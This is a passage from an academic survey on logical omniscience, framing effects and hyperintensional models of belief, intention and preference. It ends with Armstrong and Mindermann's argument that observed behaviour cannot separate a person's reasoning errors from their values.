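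Berto accepts this consequence. He thinks people fail to be logically omniscient for several unrelated reasons, and that each is easier to study if we temporarily set the others aside. A theory of missing concepts can assume unlimited deductive ability, just as a theory of falling bodies can ignore air resistance. This is a reasonable way to study the William III example, but a program that interpreted the wager with this theory would still infer that she dislikes wagers.

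Berto also denies that such an idealisation must be a standard for people to meet. A logically omniscient person who believes that it is raining also believes that either it is raining or there is life on the planet Kepler-442b, along with infinitely many similar claims. Anyone with a limited memory would waste time by drawing these conclusions.

Recent work extends the theory from belief to ignorance. In standard logics of ignorance, someone is ignorant whether A is true if she leaves open both worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false. Nobody can then be ignorant of a logical truth, which is the problem of logical omniscience in another form. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, add a second way to be ignorant. A person is ignorant whether A if and only if:

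t(A) ≰ b, or D contains both a world where A is true and a world where it is false

They treat two other kinds of ignorance similarly, not knowing something true and believing the opposite of something true, and prove that their axioms for all three are complete. On their account, William III could be ignorant of "England can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot". They mean that he was in no position to start thinking about it, not that he couldn't have recognised the sentence as true if shown it.

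But this definition doesn't count the woman with the wager as ignorant of whether 8051 is composite, because she grasps the topic and 8051 is composite at every world in D. Even this recent theory represents only the ignorance that comes from not grasping the question, so it leaves out hers, which comes from not having worked out the answer.

### The logic of framing

To explain framing, Berto and Özgün divide a person's beliefs between working memory and long-term memory. They start with a finite number of memory cells. Each cell is a pair (O, x), where O is the nonempty set of worlds compatible with the information in the cell and x is the cell's topic. The same information can appear in several cells under different topics.

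At any time, one cell is in working memory. Long-term memory combines all the cells. The worlds compatible with it, O∩, are those that belong to every O, and its topic b is the combination of all the cells' topics. There are two kinds of belief:

- She actively believes A if and only if O ⊆ |A| and t(A) ≤ x, where (O, x) is the cell in working memory.
- She passively believes A if and only if O∩ ⊆ |A| and t(A) ≤ b.

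Suppose a physician has read about survival. The cell in her working memory has survival as its topic, and its information is compatible only with worlds where 90 out of 100 patients survive. She actively believes that 90 survive. In all of those worlds 10 patients die, so the cell's information also settles that 10 die. But mortality is not part of the cell's topic, so she does not actively believe that 10 die. She believes it passively, because she has the concept of mortality and her long-term memory includes everything in the active cell. She also passively believes that 90 survive if and only if 10 die.

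The logic keeps these inferences:

- Anyone who believes "A and B" believes A and believes B, and anyone who believes both believes "A and B". This holds for active and passive belief separately.
- If A entails B and she actively believes A, she actively believes B, provided that B's topic is active. The same holds for passive belief if she grasps B's topic.
- If she actively believes A, she does not actively believe "not A".
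- If she actively believes A, she passively believes A.

It blocks the inference from believing A to believing a logically equivalent claim on another topic, even if an agent passively believes both that claim and the equivalence. It also blocks the inference from "she doesn't believe A" to "she believes that she doesn't believe A". For example, if she has never heard of quarks, she has no beliefs about them or about her lack of beliefs about them.

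If the equivalence becomes active, both topics do too, and the physician at once actively believes that ten die. The logic therefore implies that reminding people of the equivalence will activate the missing belief. If physicians still chose differently after the reminder, an inactive belief about deaths could not be the reason.

Berto and Özgün's logic can distinguish belief in a simple theorem from belief in a hard one, but the distinction depends on what the person is thinking about rather than on the theorem's difficulty. In one of their examples, someone is thinking about equations of the kind in Fermat's Last Theorem but not about the sum 7 + 5. She actively believes the theorem and only passively believes that 7 + 5 = 12. This makes sense if she already knows the theorem, but the logic cannot represent someone who is thinking about the theorem and is unsure whether it is true.

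Berto and Özgün try to stay neutral about what topics are, but their explanation of framing does not work on every account of topics. David Lewis treated a topic as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. The topic "the number of stars" puts all the worlds with no stars in one group, all those with one star in another, and so on. Dividing worlds by how many of 100 patients survive gives the same groups as dividing them by how many die. On Lewis's account, survival and mortality would therefore be one topic, and the explanation would fail. It requires topics that can differ even when they divide the worlds in the same way.

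The model also handles inconsistent beliefs less realistically than it appears to. No cell has an empty O, so active beliefs are always consistent, but conflicting beliefs can lie in different cells of long-term memory. This seems right for Lewis and his three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. However, if no world is compatible with all the cells, O∩ is empty, and Lewis would passively believe every claim whose topic he grasped.

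Berto notes a similar problem in his theory of conditional belief, or what someone would believe given some information. The theory implies that people would believe grass is not green, given that snow is both white and not white and that grass is green. They don't draw conclusions about unrelated topics, but they still believe too much. He thinks adding impossible worlds would help, though the restrictions such worlds need can look artificial.

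Berto says that he and Özgün have no empirical evidence of a deep connection between framing and the two kinds of memory, and calls the connection a conjecture. The logic also does not represent survival as good or death as bad. It allows a physician to think of one without the other, but does not explain why thinking of survival makes surgery more attractive.

### No closure or full closure

Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that shows how permissive awareness sets and impossible worlds can be. For any finite set of sentences, there is an awareness model in which someone explicitly believes exactly those sentences, and an impossible-worlds model in which she believes exactly those. In the proof, the awareness model has an empty D and the chosen sentences in S. The impossible-worlds model has a D that contains a single impossible world with the chosen sentences on its list. It follows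 that neither kind of model has any laws of belief beyond ordinary propositional logic.

Some departures from logic are realistic. Berto asks whether someone who is distracted might believe a conjunction and fail to believe one of its parts. But a model that allows any set of beliefs puts no limits on how a person's beliefs fit together. An observer who knows that a woman believes both that it is raining and that she needs an umbrella if it is raining could not even infer that she believes she needs an umbrella.

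The obvious compromise is to let people miss difficult consequences but not easy ones. Lewis wrote to the philosopher Graham Priest that he found himself reasoning about subtly impossible situations but rejecting suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, and that he did not understand the distinction. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring tries to make the distinction precise and proves that it cannot yield a model in which people miss only the difficult consequences.

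He considers people who never miss a conclusion that is one step away, where a step is a single application of a rule of logic. Roughly, a world is blatantly impossible if one step leads from sentences true there to a contradiction. His result is that no collection of worlds can have all three of these properties:

- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world is complete, so that for each sentence, either it or its negation is true there.
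- None of the worlds is blatantly impossible.

In outline, the argument considers a complete world that is not blatantly impossible, and any proof that starts from sentences true there. Suppose the conclusion of the first step were not true at this world. Because the world is complete, the negation of that conclusion would be true, so a single step would lead to a contradiction and the world would be blatantly impossible. The conclusion of the first step is therefore true there, and by the same reasoning so is the conclusion of every later step. If the world were impossible, some proof from sentences true there would end in a contradiction. That contradiction would also be true there, which would make the world blatantly impossible. The world must therefore be possible.

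Bjerring's proof concerns propositional logic, but the wager shows the same difficulty in arithmetic. The following three sums establish that 83 × 97 = 8051:

- 83 × 90 = 7470
- 83 × 7 = 581
- 7470 + 581 = 8051

In a complete world where 8051 is prime, some step in this calculation must be false. For example, 7470 and 581 might not add up to 8051. The woman would reject that at once if she considered it, but she can doubt that 8051 is composite only if she treats some such world as possible.

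We could escape the theorem by using incomplete worlds, where neither a conclusion nor its negation is true. The mistake in the sum would then be a gap instead of a falsehood. But a person who hadn't ruled out such worlds could still believe the premises of a one-step argument without believing its conclusion, which the compromise was meant to prevent.

The argument does not depend on worlds, either. Bjerring and Skipper point out that if someone believes every easy consequence of what she believes, then she also believes the easy consequences of those consequences, and so on, so she believes everything that can be reached by a series of easy steps. Elga and Rayo found the same result with a single set of credences.

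Topic-sensitive belief has definite laws, so it avoids the first horn of the dilemma. It still faces the second, because it allows no failure of reasoning about topics the person understands.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Bjerring and Skipper reply to the dilemma by separating what people believe from what they can infer. If you believe that it is snowing heavily, and that you should wear a winter jacket if it is, you may not yet believe that you should wear a jacket. But if someone asks whether you should, you can say yes immediately. On their account, the question prompts a step of reasoning that changes your beliefs.

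Their model has a set R of inference rules and a number n of steps that a person can easily take. A claim is a trivial consequence of her beliefs if she can derive it from them by at most n applications of rules in R. She counts as logically competent if, for any trivial consequence of her present beliefs, she can move to new beliefs that include it. She need not already believe the consequence, and competence does not require her to believe everything she could derive by repeating such moves, since each further move would take more reasoning.

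If n is 0, she can infer nothing new. As n grows without limit, she can infer everything the rules allow. What she can infer also depends on which rules she has. If her only rule is to infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", then from these two beliefs she can infer only "not A", however many steps she takes. Bjerring and Skipper leave R and n open so that others can fit them to different reasoners, including computer programs. Mai (2024) proposes a similar logic that also combines impossible worlds with changes of belief.

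This seems to be the right kind of answer to the dilemma, because repeating a step takes effort and a theory of belief should account for that effort. But the number of steps in a proof is not always a good measure of how hard the proof is to find. A schoolteacher can check that 83 × 97 = 8051 in a few steps. If n is large enough to allow those steps, then "8051 is composite" counts as a trivial consequence of her beliefs, and she should be able to say yes as soon as someone asks, when in fact she would first have to find 83 and 97.

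Halpern and Pucella describe another theory, algorithmic knowledge, that fits this case better. A person has a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for each question, and she knows a claim if and only if the procedure returns "yes". Suppose her procedure tries the first ten primes as divisors and factors any expression written as a difference of squares. When she uses it to test whether a number is composite, it returns "?" for 8051 but "yes" for the same number written as 90² − 7². The result thus depends on how someone describes the number as well as on how long she searches.

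This theory has no general laws of belief either, because the procedure could be anything. All its predictions come from the procedure we choose, so we need evidence about how the person reasons. We need the same kind of evidence for the limited planners discussed earlier.

### Which inferences each model keeps

The table shows whether someone who believes the premises must also believe the conclusion. It assumes no restrictions on awareness sets or on the sentences true at impossible worlds. If a person is aware of a sentence whenever she is aware of the basic sentences in it, awareness follows the same pattern as topic-sensitive belief, except that she must be aware of B's basic sentences rather than grasp B's topic. Passive belief in the logic of framing also follows that pattern.

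| Inference | Awareness | Impossible worlds | Topic-sensitive belief | Active belief in the logic of framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "A and B" to "B and A" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From "A and B" to A | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From A and B separately to "A and B" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From A and "if A then B" to B | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From A to "A or B" | No | No | If she grasps B's topic | If B's topic is active |
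| From A to any B that A entails | No | No | If she grasps B's topic | If B's topic is active |
| From A to any B equivalent to A | No | No | If she grasps B's topic | If B's topic is active |
| From no premises to a logical truth | No | No | If she grasps its topic | If its topic is active |

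## Models in which preference distinguishes logically equivalent options

The theories of belief in the last section explain framing effects by something missing from a person's thoughts, such as the connection between 90 patients surviving and 10 dying. But someone could have the connection in mind and still choose differently depending on the wording. In *Framing-Effects*, Bourgeois-Gironde defines framing effects as cases where people realise that two options are equivalent but focus on one description and disregard the other, for example by focusing on the number of survivors and disregarding the number of deaths, or the reverse. He suggests adding an axiom to decision theory that restricts when we can swap equivalent claims in statements of how much a person values something, though his outline leaves the derivation for later.

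If he is right, a finer model of belief will not be enough, because a person who attaches value to the descriptions themselves can't have a single reward function over outcomes. Someone who merely believes different things about two descriptions, or who compares the same outcomes differently after reading each, still can.

### Intending a filling but not the pain

Someone who has a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt, intends to get the filling but doesn't intend to be in pain. Suppose we analyse intention as Hintikka analysed belief, so that a person intends whatever is true at every world where she carries out her intentions. If the filling hurts at all of those worlds, the analysis implies that she intends the pain. Philosophers call this the side-effect problem, and it closely resembles the problem of logical omniscience.

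Ignorance explains some cases. A man may intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because he does not know that cysteine comes from animals. The woman at the dentist knows about the pain, so her case needs another explanation. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, propose that people can intend only what they believe they control. They argue that this condition also blocks inferences between equivalent claims, and give two examples.

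- A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment gives him a 50 per cent chance of keeping them. When he agrees to it, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth. He doesn't intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them.
- A citizen of a monarchy pays her taxes to stay out of trouble. The monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so her taxes are paid if and only if her paid taxes go on ceremonies. She intends to pay, but she doesn't intend to fund the ceremonies.

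Both people know the equivalence, so neither a lesson nor more time to think would change what they intend.

Khaitovich and Özgün make intention relative to a decision problem, the question of what to do that a person is trying to settle. Let G be the set of worlds where she carries out her intentions, let d be her decision problem, and let s(A) be the set of problems that bringing about A would at least partly solve. She intends A if and only if:

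G ⊆ |A| and d ∈ s(A)

If the patient's problem is how to improve his chance of keeping his teeth, then "he has a 50 per cent chance of keeping them" partly solves it. "He has a 50 per cent chance of losing them" need not, although it is true in the same possible worlds. Whether a claim partly solves his problem does not depend on what he knows, so he can know that the two claims are equivalent and intend only one.

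Several rules survive:

- Nobody intends both A and "not A".
- A person intends "A and B" if and only if she intends A and intends B.
- If A necessarily implies B and she intends A, she also intends B, provided that B at least partly solves her decision problem.

The last rule replaces closure under entailment. It has the same form as the rule for topic-sensitive belief, with decision problems in place of topics. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms yield every inference valid in their models and no others.

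### Decision problems as partitions

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein had already proposed a theory in 2023 in which intention is relative to a decision problem. Khaitovich and Özgün describe a decision problem in this theory as a partition, which divides all the possible worlds into groups that don't overlap. Each group is a complete solution, and any combination of groups is a partial one. For example, someone who has to reach the railway station might consider going by bus, by tram or on foot. If the bus and the tram leave from the same stop and take about the same time, she can intend to take one or the other without deciding which.

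In the first version of the model, a person can intend a claim only if the worlds where it is true make up one or more whole groups. This handles the dentist case, because the woman can't intend the pain if her decision problem doesn't separate worlds with pain from worlds without it. But logically equivalent claims are true at the same worlds, so if she can intend one, she can intend the other.

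Their second version compares a claim's subject matter with the decision problem. This separates some equivalent claims, such as "she pays" and "she pays, and either it rains or it doesn't", because the second is also about the rain. But subject matters are partitions too, and two basic sentences true at the same worlds divide the worlds in the same way. So if we treat the two claims about the taxpayer's taxes as basic sentences, the model still implies that she intends to fund the ceremonies. Lewis's account of topics failed to separate survival from mortality for the same reason.

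In another example from Khaitovich and Özgün, a customer asks a ticket clerk for a seat on train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but he just looks for the right number in a pile of 48 tickets. They hold that he intends to sell a ticket for that train but doesn't intend to sell one for platform 2. The partition model can't represent this, because any partition that separates the trains also separates the platforms. Their own theory can. It treats decision problems as basic objects with no internal structure, so solving one problem can settle another without the second being part of the first.

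This freedom requires whoever builds the model to stipulate which claims solve which problems. The theory is supposed to rest on control, but Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control for later work. The verdict also depends on treating the two claims about the patient's teeth as separate basic sentences, because in Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, compound claims built from the same basic sentences always solve the same problems.

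It is also unclear whether these people value equivalent claims differently. The patient prefers treatment to certain loss of his teeth, and he chose it knowing that it carries a 50 per cent chance of losing them. He would presumably rank that prospect the same against others under either description. The taxpayer might well prefer her money to go to a hospital, but an ordinary reward function can represent that preference if it covers worlds where the monarch behaves differently. The examples give good reason to distinguish equivalent intentions, but a program could describe what these two people want without doing so.

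### Deriving impossible states from choices

Economists have studied the problem through people's choices. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box. The person reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, this implies that the box contains $200, so the standard theory predicts that a rational person will take the box.

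The obvious repair is to add impossible states, where the digit is 1 although it isn't, and apply Savage's theory as before. Lipman has three objections to this:

- Savage's theory requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, so adding states gives a person with limited reasoning many more options to compare. If she can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, she needs at least 100,000 states.
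- Some of the added states are very strange. Someone who doesn't realise that 200 × 1 = 200 needs a state where it is false, and it is hard to justify including one.
- The theory also requires sensible preferences given any event. But what should someone prefer on learning that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a?

Lipman therefore starts with the possible states alone and derives the impossible ones from a person's choices. He takes as given a separate preference ordering for each set of information she might receive. The usual theory identifies information with the states it leaves open, so it treats logically equivalent pieces of information as identical, whereas Lipman treats them as different.

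Ordinary expected utility theory implies that if two sets of information, I and J, are true in the same possible states, a person has the same preferences after receiving either. Lipman drops this principle. He counts her as *recognising* I and J as equivalent if they are true in the same possible states and also lead her to the same preferences. I is at least as informative to her as J if she recognises I as equivalent to I and J together, so that adding J changes nothing. He then requires two things:

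- If I is at least as informative to her as J, and J as K, then I is at least as informative as K.
- I is at least as informative as J if and only if it is at least as informative as each item in J.

He proves that we can add impossible states that match exactly the equivalences she recognises if and only if her preferences meet these two conditions. Under further technical assumptions, we can then represent her as maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of states, with one probability distribution and one utility function.

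For example, in a variant of the wager, the woman chooses between A, which pays $100 if a hidden number is composite, and B, which pays $60 for certain. The number is either 8051 or 8053, which is prime. Suppose she picks B if she hears that the number is 8051, and A if she hears that it is 83 × 97. Both statements are true in the same possible state, so to represent her choices, we add an impossible state where the number is 8051 but isn't 83 × 97, and where A pays nothing. Suppose she finds this impossible state as likely as the possible state where the number is 8051.

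| What she hears | States left open | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is 8051 | The possible one and the impossible one | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | B |
| The number is 83 × 97 | The possible one | $100 | A |

The agent's preferences differ between logically equivalent pieces of information, but she values money the same way throughout. The theory attributes the whole difference to her beliefs. Lipman explicitly sets aside people who know that two descriptions are equivalent but still react to them differently. An observer could not tell from her choices alone whether she is one of them.

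His two conditions also exclude some of the most common failures of reasoning. Suppose the woman has time for only one step. If she is told that 8051 is 90² − 7², she can work out that it is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). If she is instead told that it is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), she can work out that it is 83 × 97. The first hint is then as informative to her as the second, and the second is as informative as the factors, but the first is not as informative as the factors. This violates the first condition, and Lipman acknowledges that the condition rules out anyone with a fixed amount of time for computation. The second condition rules out people who know two things separately but don't put them together. The theory therefore fits neither the limited planners described earlier nor the fragmented believers.

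The same preferences can fit more than one set of added states, so an observer would also have to interpret these states with care. Restrictions on a person's reasoning narrow the choice of sets. For example, if she never misses an implication from one single claim to another, we can build every impossible state by taking what several possible states have in common and pooling the results. In an earlier working paper, Lipman gives conditions on preferences under which her logic is a version of one that Rescher and Brandom proposed in 1979 for reasoning with inconsistencies. An observer could then infer her logic from her preferences, as economists infer utilities and probabilities.

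But the added states need not represent logical mistakes. Lipman considers someone who recognises every equivalence but violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which roughly requires that a choice between two options not depend on states where they have the same outcome. Adding states can make this person, too, appear to maximise expected utility. So an observer who needs extra states to explain someone's choices can't conclude that the person has overlooked anything.

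### Options as programs

In Lipman's theory, as in Savage's, a bet that pays $100 in every possible state is the same option as a plain $100. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) instead let a person choose between descriptions. Each option is a short program, such as "if 8051 is composite, then $100, else nothing". The programs combine basic choices from a finite list with tests, which are sentences about the world.

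The person also has a theory, a set of tests that she takes to be true. It might include "90² − 7² is composite" but leave out "8051 is composite". Her theory rules out some combinations of truth values for the basic tests. For each remaining combination, a program selects one basic choice.

A cancellation axiom replaces the assumption that equivalent options are interchangeable. Take two lists of programs, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ. Suppose that for every combination her theory allows, the two lists select the same basic choices the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. Writing ≽ for "is at least as good as", the axiom is:

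If aᵢ ≽ bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then bₙ ≽ aₙ.

For example, let the first list contain "if t, surgery, else radiation" and "if t, radiation, else surgery", and let the second contain "surgery" and "radiation". Each list yields surgery once and radiation once, whether or not t is true. If a patient finds the first conditional programme at least as good as plain surgery, she must find plain radiation at least as good as the second conditional programme. Otherwise she would rank the first list above the second, even though both yield the same treatments.

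The axiom implies that preferences are transitive and that a person is indifferent between any two programs that are equivalent according to her own theory. She may still prefer one of two logically equivalent programs if they are not equivalent according to her theory.

Blume and colleagues prove that a person who can compare all her options satisfies this axiom if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability distribution and a utility function such that she prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. The states can be the combinations that her theory allows. If she cannot compare some options, the theorem needs a slightly stronger axiom, and the representation uses several probability distributions or several utility functions. She then prefers one option to another only when all of them agree.

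They apply this to the lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues, treating "ninety live through surgery" and "ten die during surgery" as separate tests. If a patient's theory includes the equivalence of these two statements and of the other matching figures, she must make the same choice after either description. If not, she may choose surgery after one and radiation after the other while still maximising expected utility.

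They discuss other cases of the same kind. In a 1993 experiment, people would pay more for insurance covering hospital stays for any disease than for insurance covering hospital stays for any reason, although the second policy covers everything the first does. Benartzi and Thaler found that many employees split their retirement savings equally between whatever two funds were on offer. If one fund holds stocks and the other holds bonds, an equal split puts half the savings in each. If the bond fund is replaced by one that is half stocks and half bonds, employees could get the same result by putting everything into the mixed fund, but many still split their savings equally and end up with three quarters in stocks.

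The theory also gives a simple explanation of why the woman might refuse a bet that 8051 is composite but accept one that 90² − 7² is composite. Only the second claim is in her theory, and her desire for money is the same in both cases. The model of trial division could not plausibly explain these choices.

So far she still knows all of propositional logic. Blume and colleagues remove this assumption by letting each test in her options be true or false independently of the others, even if logic connects them. She can then fail to see that "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is equivalent to a longer formula. To limit what this permits, they let her theory include rules, such as the rule that "t₁ and t₂" is true in the same states as "t₂ and t₁". The representation theorems still hold.

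### What the theorems leave open

It might seem that a program could now observe someone's choices, check the axiom and read off her utility function. The theorems deliver much less than that. Suppose that there is one test t and two basic choices, a and b, and that she ranks the possible programs as follows:

a ≻ "if t then a else b" ≻ "if t then b else a" ≻ b

Blume and colleagues point out that this ranking fits any probability of t above one half, combined with any utility function that assigns a higher value to a than to b. We can infer that she prefers a to b and thinks t more likely than not, but not how strongly she prefers a or how likely she thinks t is. Savage's theory avoids this problem by assuming infinitely many states and preferences over every function from states to outcomes, but no observer could collect all those preferences from a real person.

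The representation also includes the outcomes. In the proof, the utility of a basic choice may at first vary from state to state. A second step redefines the outcomes so that utility depends on the outcome alone. So if a patient's choice changes with the wording, we could say that she thinks surgery is more likely to go well under one description, or just as well that surgery described by its deaths is a different outcome, which she likes less. Blume and colleagues conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if we have an independent reason to choose one set of outcomes.

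In some cases we do have a reason, as with insurance or investments, where the outcomes are presumably sums of money. A further theorem covers such cases, but it needs more assumptions, including that there is a best and a worst outcome, that options can be mixed at random, and that the ranking of outcomes doesn't change with the result of any test. This last assumption rules out a dislike of the wording, much as the single reward function did in the model based on Elga and Rayo's access tables.

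### Changing how outcomes are compared

Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, explains framing without changing either beliefs or the ranking of outcomes. A ranking of worlds doesn't by itself rank propositions, because a proposition can be true at many worlds. We also need a rule for extending the ranking from worlds to sets of worlds, which logicians call a lifting scheme. Two of the common ones are:

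- *Compare the best.* B is at least as good as A if every world in A has some world in B that is at least as good.
- *Compare the worst.* B is at least as good as A if every world in B has some world in A that is no better.

In the disease problem, the certain programme corresponds to a single outcome, 200 people saved. The gamble corresponds to two possible outcomes, nobody saved or all 600 saved. Everyone agrees that saving 600 is better than saving 200, which is better than saving nobody.

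| Scheme | Is the gamble at least as good as the certain programme? | Is the certain programme at least as good as the gamble? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the best | Yes, because saving 600 is better than saving 200 | No, because it can't match saving 600 |
| Compare the worst | No, because saving nobody is worse than saving 200 | Yes, because saving 200 is better than saving nobody |

Chang suggests that people compare the programmes' worst outcomes after reading about survival and their best outcomes after reading about deaths. They would then choose the certain programme in the survival version and the gamble in the deaths version, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

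A change in the ranking of worlds, rather than in the scheme, is a poor explanation of the switch. Suppose someone always compares the best outcomes, but after reading about survival she ranks saving 200 above saving 600. She would choose the certain programme, but she would also choose to save 200 people when she could save all 600 for certain, which is absurd. Chang proves a general result for schemes that rank two fully specified outcomes just as the person ranks the corresponding worlds. If changing the ranking always had the same effect as changing the scheme, then neither could have changed.

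*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) represents a change of desire by reordering worlds. In its example, a vehicle at a crossroads learns that the other vehicle is an ambulance, and then ranks every world where the ambulance loses no time above every world where it does. Reordering seems right for someone who acquires a new aim, but it can't produce a framing effect, because the worlds where 90 patients survive are the same worlds where 10 die.

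Chang's proposal is attractive for inferring preferences because one ranking of outcomes can explain both choices. But it leaves out probability. Someone who compared only the best outcomes would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 600, with nobody saved otherwise, to saving 200 for certain. The logic also doesn't explain why reading about deaths should make people look at the best outcomes. As long as the scheme stays the same, preference depends only on the worlds where each claim is true, so a patient who reads both descriptions of surgery side by side and applies one scheme to them must value them equally.

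### The number of contents

All these theories allow finer distinctions in a person's attitudes, so an observer has more hypotheses to consider. Three independent basic claims give 8 worlds and 2⁸ = 256 propositions. Suppose we also distinguish claims by which of the three basic claims appear in them, so that p and "p and (q or not q)" have different contents. With k basic claims, we can state 2 to the power 2ᵏ different truth conditions.

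| Basic claims used | Ways to choose them | Truth conditions for each | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Two | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Three | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Total | | | 318 |

In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, the decision problems that a claim helps to solve depend only on the basic claims it contains, so with three basic claims the logic can distinguish at most 318 contents. The first row needs a symbol for a truth that mentions no basic claim, which their language includes. Without it, the total would be 316.

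This is only 24 per cent more than 256. With four basic claims the increase is under 2 per cent, from 65,536 to 66,674. The increase is larger when some basic claims are equivalent to each other, as in framing effects. If one claim is that 90 patients survive, another is that 10 die, and the third is unrelated, there are only 4 possible worlds and 16 propositions, but 66 contents.

A person who can distinguish any two sentences could value p, "not not p", "not not not not p" and so on differently without end. Blume and colleagues avoid this by restricting her options to a finite list of tests. Even so, ten tests can be true or false in 1,024 combinations if logic doesn't connect them, compared with at most 8 if all ten are built from three basic claims and she reasons perfectly about them.

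The number of contents matters less than whether their values depend on one another. An ordinary reward function for three basic claims assigns one number to each of the 8 worlds. Jeffrey's formula combines these numbers with the person's probabilities to determine the value of every proposition except contradictions. If each of the 318 contents could have an independent value, the observer would have to learn 318 numbers and could infer nothing about one content's value from another's. Even if the person could only like or dislike each item, there would be about 5 × 10⁹⁵ possible patterns across the contents, compared with 256 across the worlds.

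The theories of choice avoid this by changing something other than the values. In the theory of options as programs, an observer who knows the outcomes could keep one utility function and add a hypothesis about which equivalences the person accepts. Chang lists 18 lifting schemes from the literature, so an observer who allowed a separate scheme for each of two descriptions would have 324 combinations for each ranking of worlds. That is manageable, although some of the schemes produce intransitive preferences.

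### Untested on human choices

Nobody seems to have fitted any of these models to human choices to infer a reward function. The work on intention and on preference lifting consists of definitions and proofs. Lipman offers no applications, and doubts whether anyone could observe enough of a person's preferences under different information to test his model conclusively. Blume and colleagues show that published experiments are compatible with their theory, and argue that one could in principle test hypotheses about which equivalences a person accepts, but they don't estimate anyone's probabilities or utilities.

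The best-known experiments would not provide suitable data. Nobody in the disease problem read both versions, so the results don't show which equivalences any one person accepts. An observer would need the same person's choices under both descriptions, made far enough apart that she doesn't simply repeat her first answer. The observer would also need her choices between fully specified outcomes, such as exactly 200 people saved and exactly 300 saved, described in terms of lives on one occasion and deaths on another. A change of lifting scheme can't affect those choices, because each option corresponds to a single world.

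## Can reasoning errors be told apart from values?

Suppose an observer knew what a person would choose in every situation, however the choice was described and however long she had to think. The observer still could not work out from this alone what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate reasoning errors from values, even for an observer who knows a person's whole policy. A policy π here is one action for every state. They represent the person's values as a reward function R and their reasoning as a planner p, which can be any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner and reward function fit the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, such a planner exists, because p can return π whatever reward function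 it receives. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, only some pairings of reward function and planner.

### Five explanations of the same choices

The woman with the wager tries dividing 8051 by ten numbers, gives up and takes the $60. The rows of this table predict that choice and all her future behavior equally well.

| | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Searches for a while, then picks what she expects to bring more of what she wants | More money |
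| Reversed | Searches for a while, then picks what she expects to bring less of what she wants | Less money |
| Fully rational | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Fully anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Does what she in fact does, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything |

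A helpful program would act differently depending on which row it adopts. It would tell her to pick A under the first row, try to make her poorer under the second, and leave her alone under the third, where whatever she does is already perfect.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling a reward function doesn't change which actions are optimal, and an observer can resolve many other ambiguities by watching someone act optimally in enough different environments. Watching more environments doesn't help separate reasoning errors from values, because the observer in this problem already knows what the person would do in every environment.

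A program cannot rule out large losses by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that any reward function might be the right one. Under these assumptions, whatever policy the program follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

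### Why simplicity does not help

The last three rows look contrived, so one might expect a general preference for simple explanations to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any compatible pair is enough to generate the policy, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
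2. Given the policy, a few lines of code produce each of the last three pairs, so these pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

The reversed pair needs a separate argument. Adding a minus sign in front of the sensible pair's reward function and another inside its planner gives the reversed pair, so the two have nearly the same complexity. A common prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the length of its program. If the two minus signs took five bits, the sensible pair would start out 32 times as likely as the reversed one. Observing more actions would not change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same actions. In a programming language that made the reversed pair shorter, it would start out more likely.

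Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the last three. It has to specify the size of every human bias, including that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, so a sensible pair has to specify whose judgement it follows. This conjecture is unproven, but even if it is wrong, the reversed pair would remain a problem because it is about as simple as the sensible one.

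Changing the measure doesn't seem to help much. If we also count running time, the indifferent pair does as well as before, since it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the last three rows, but we could get around this by splitting the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the fully rational pair in the other.

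The theorem is compatible with people knowing what others want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Logical omniscience and Boltzmann choice are assumptions about how people reason. A program that drops them has to make other assumptions about it.

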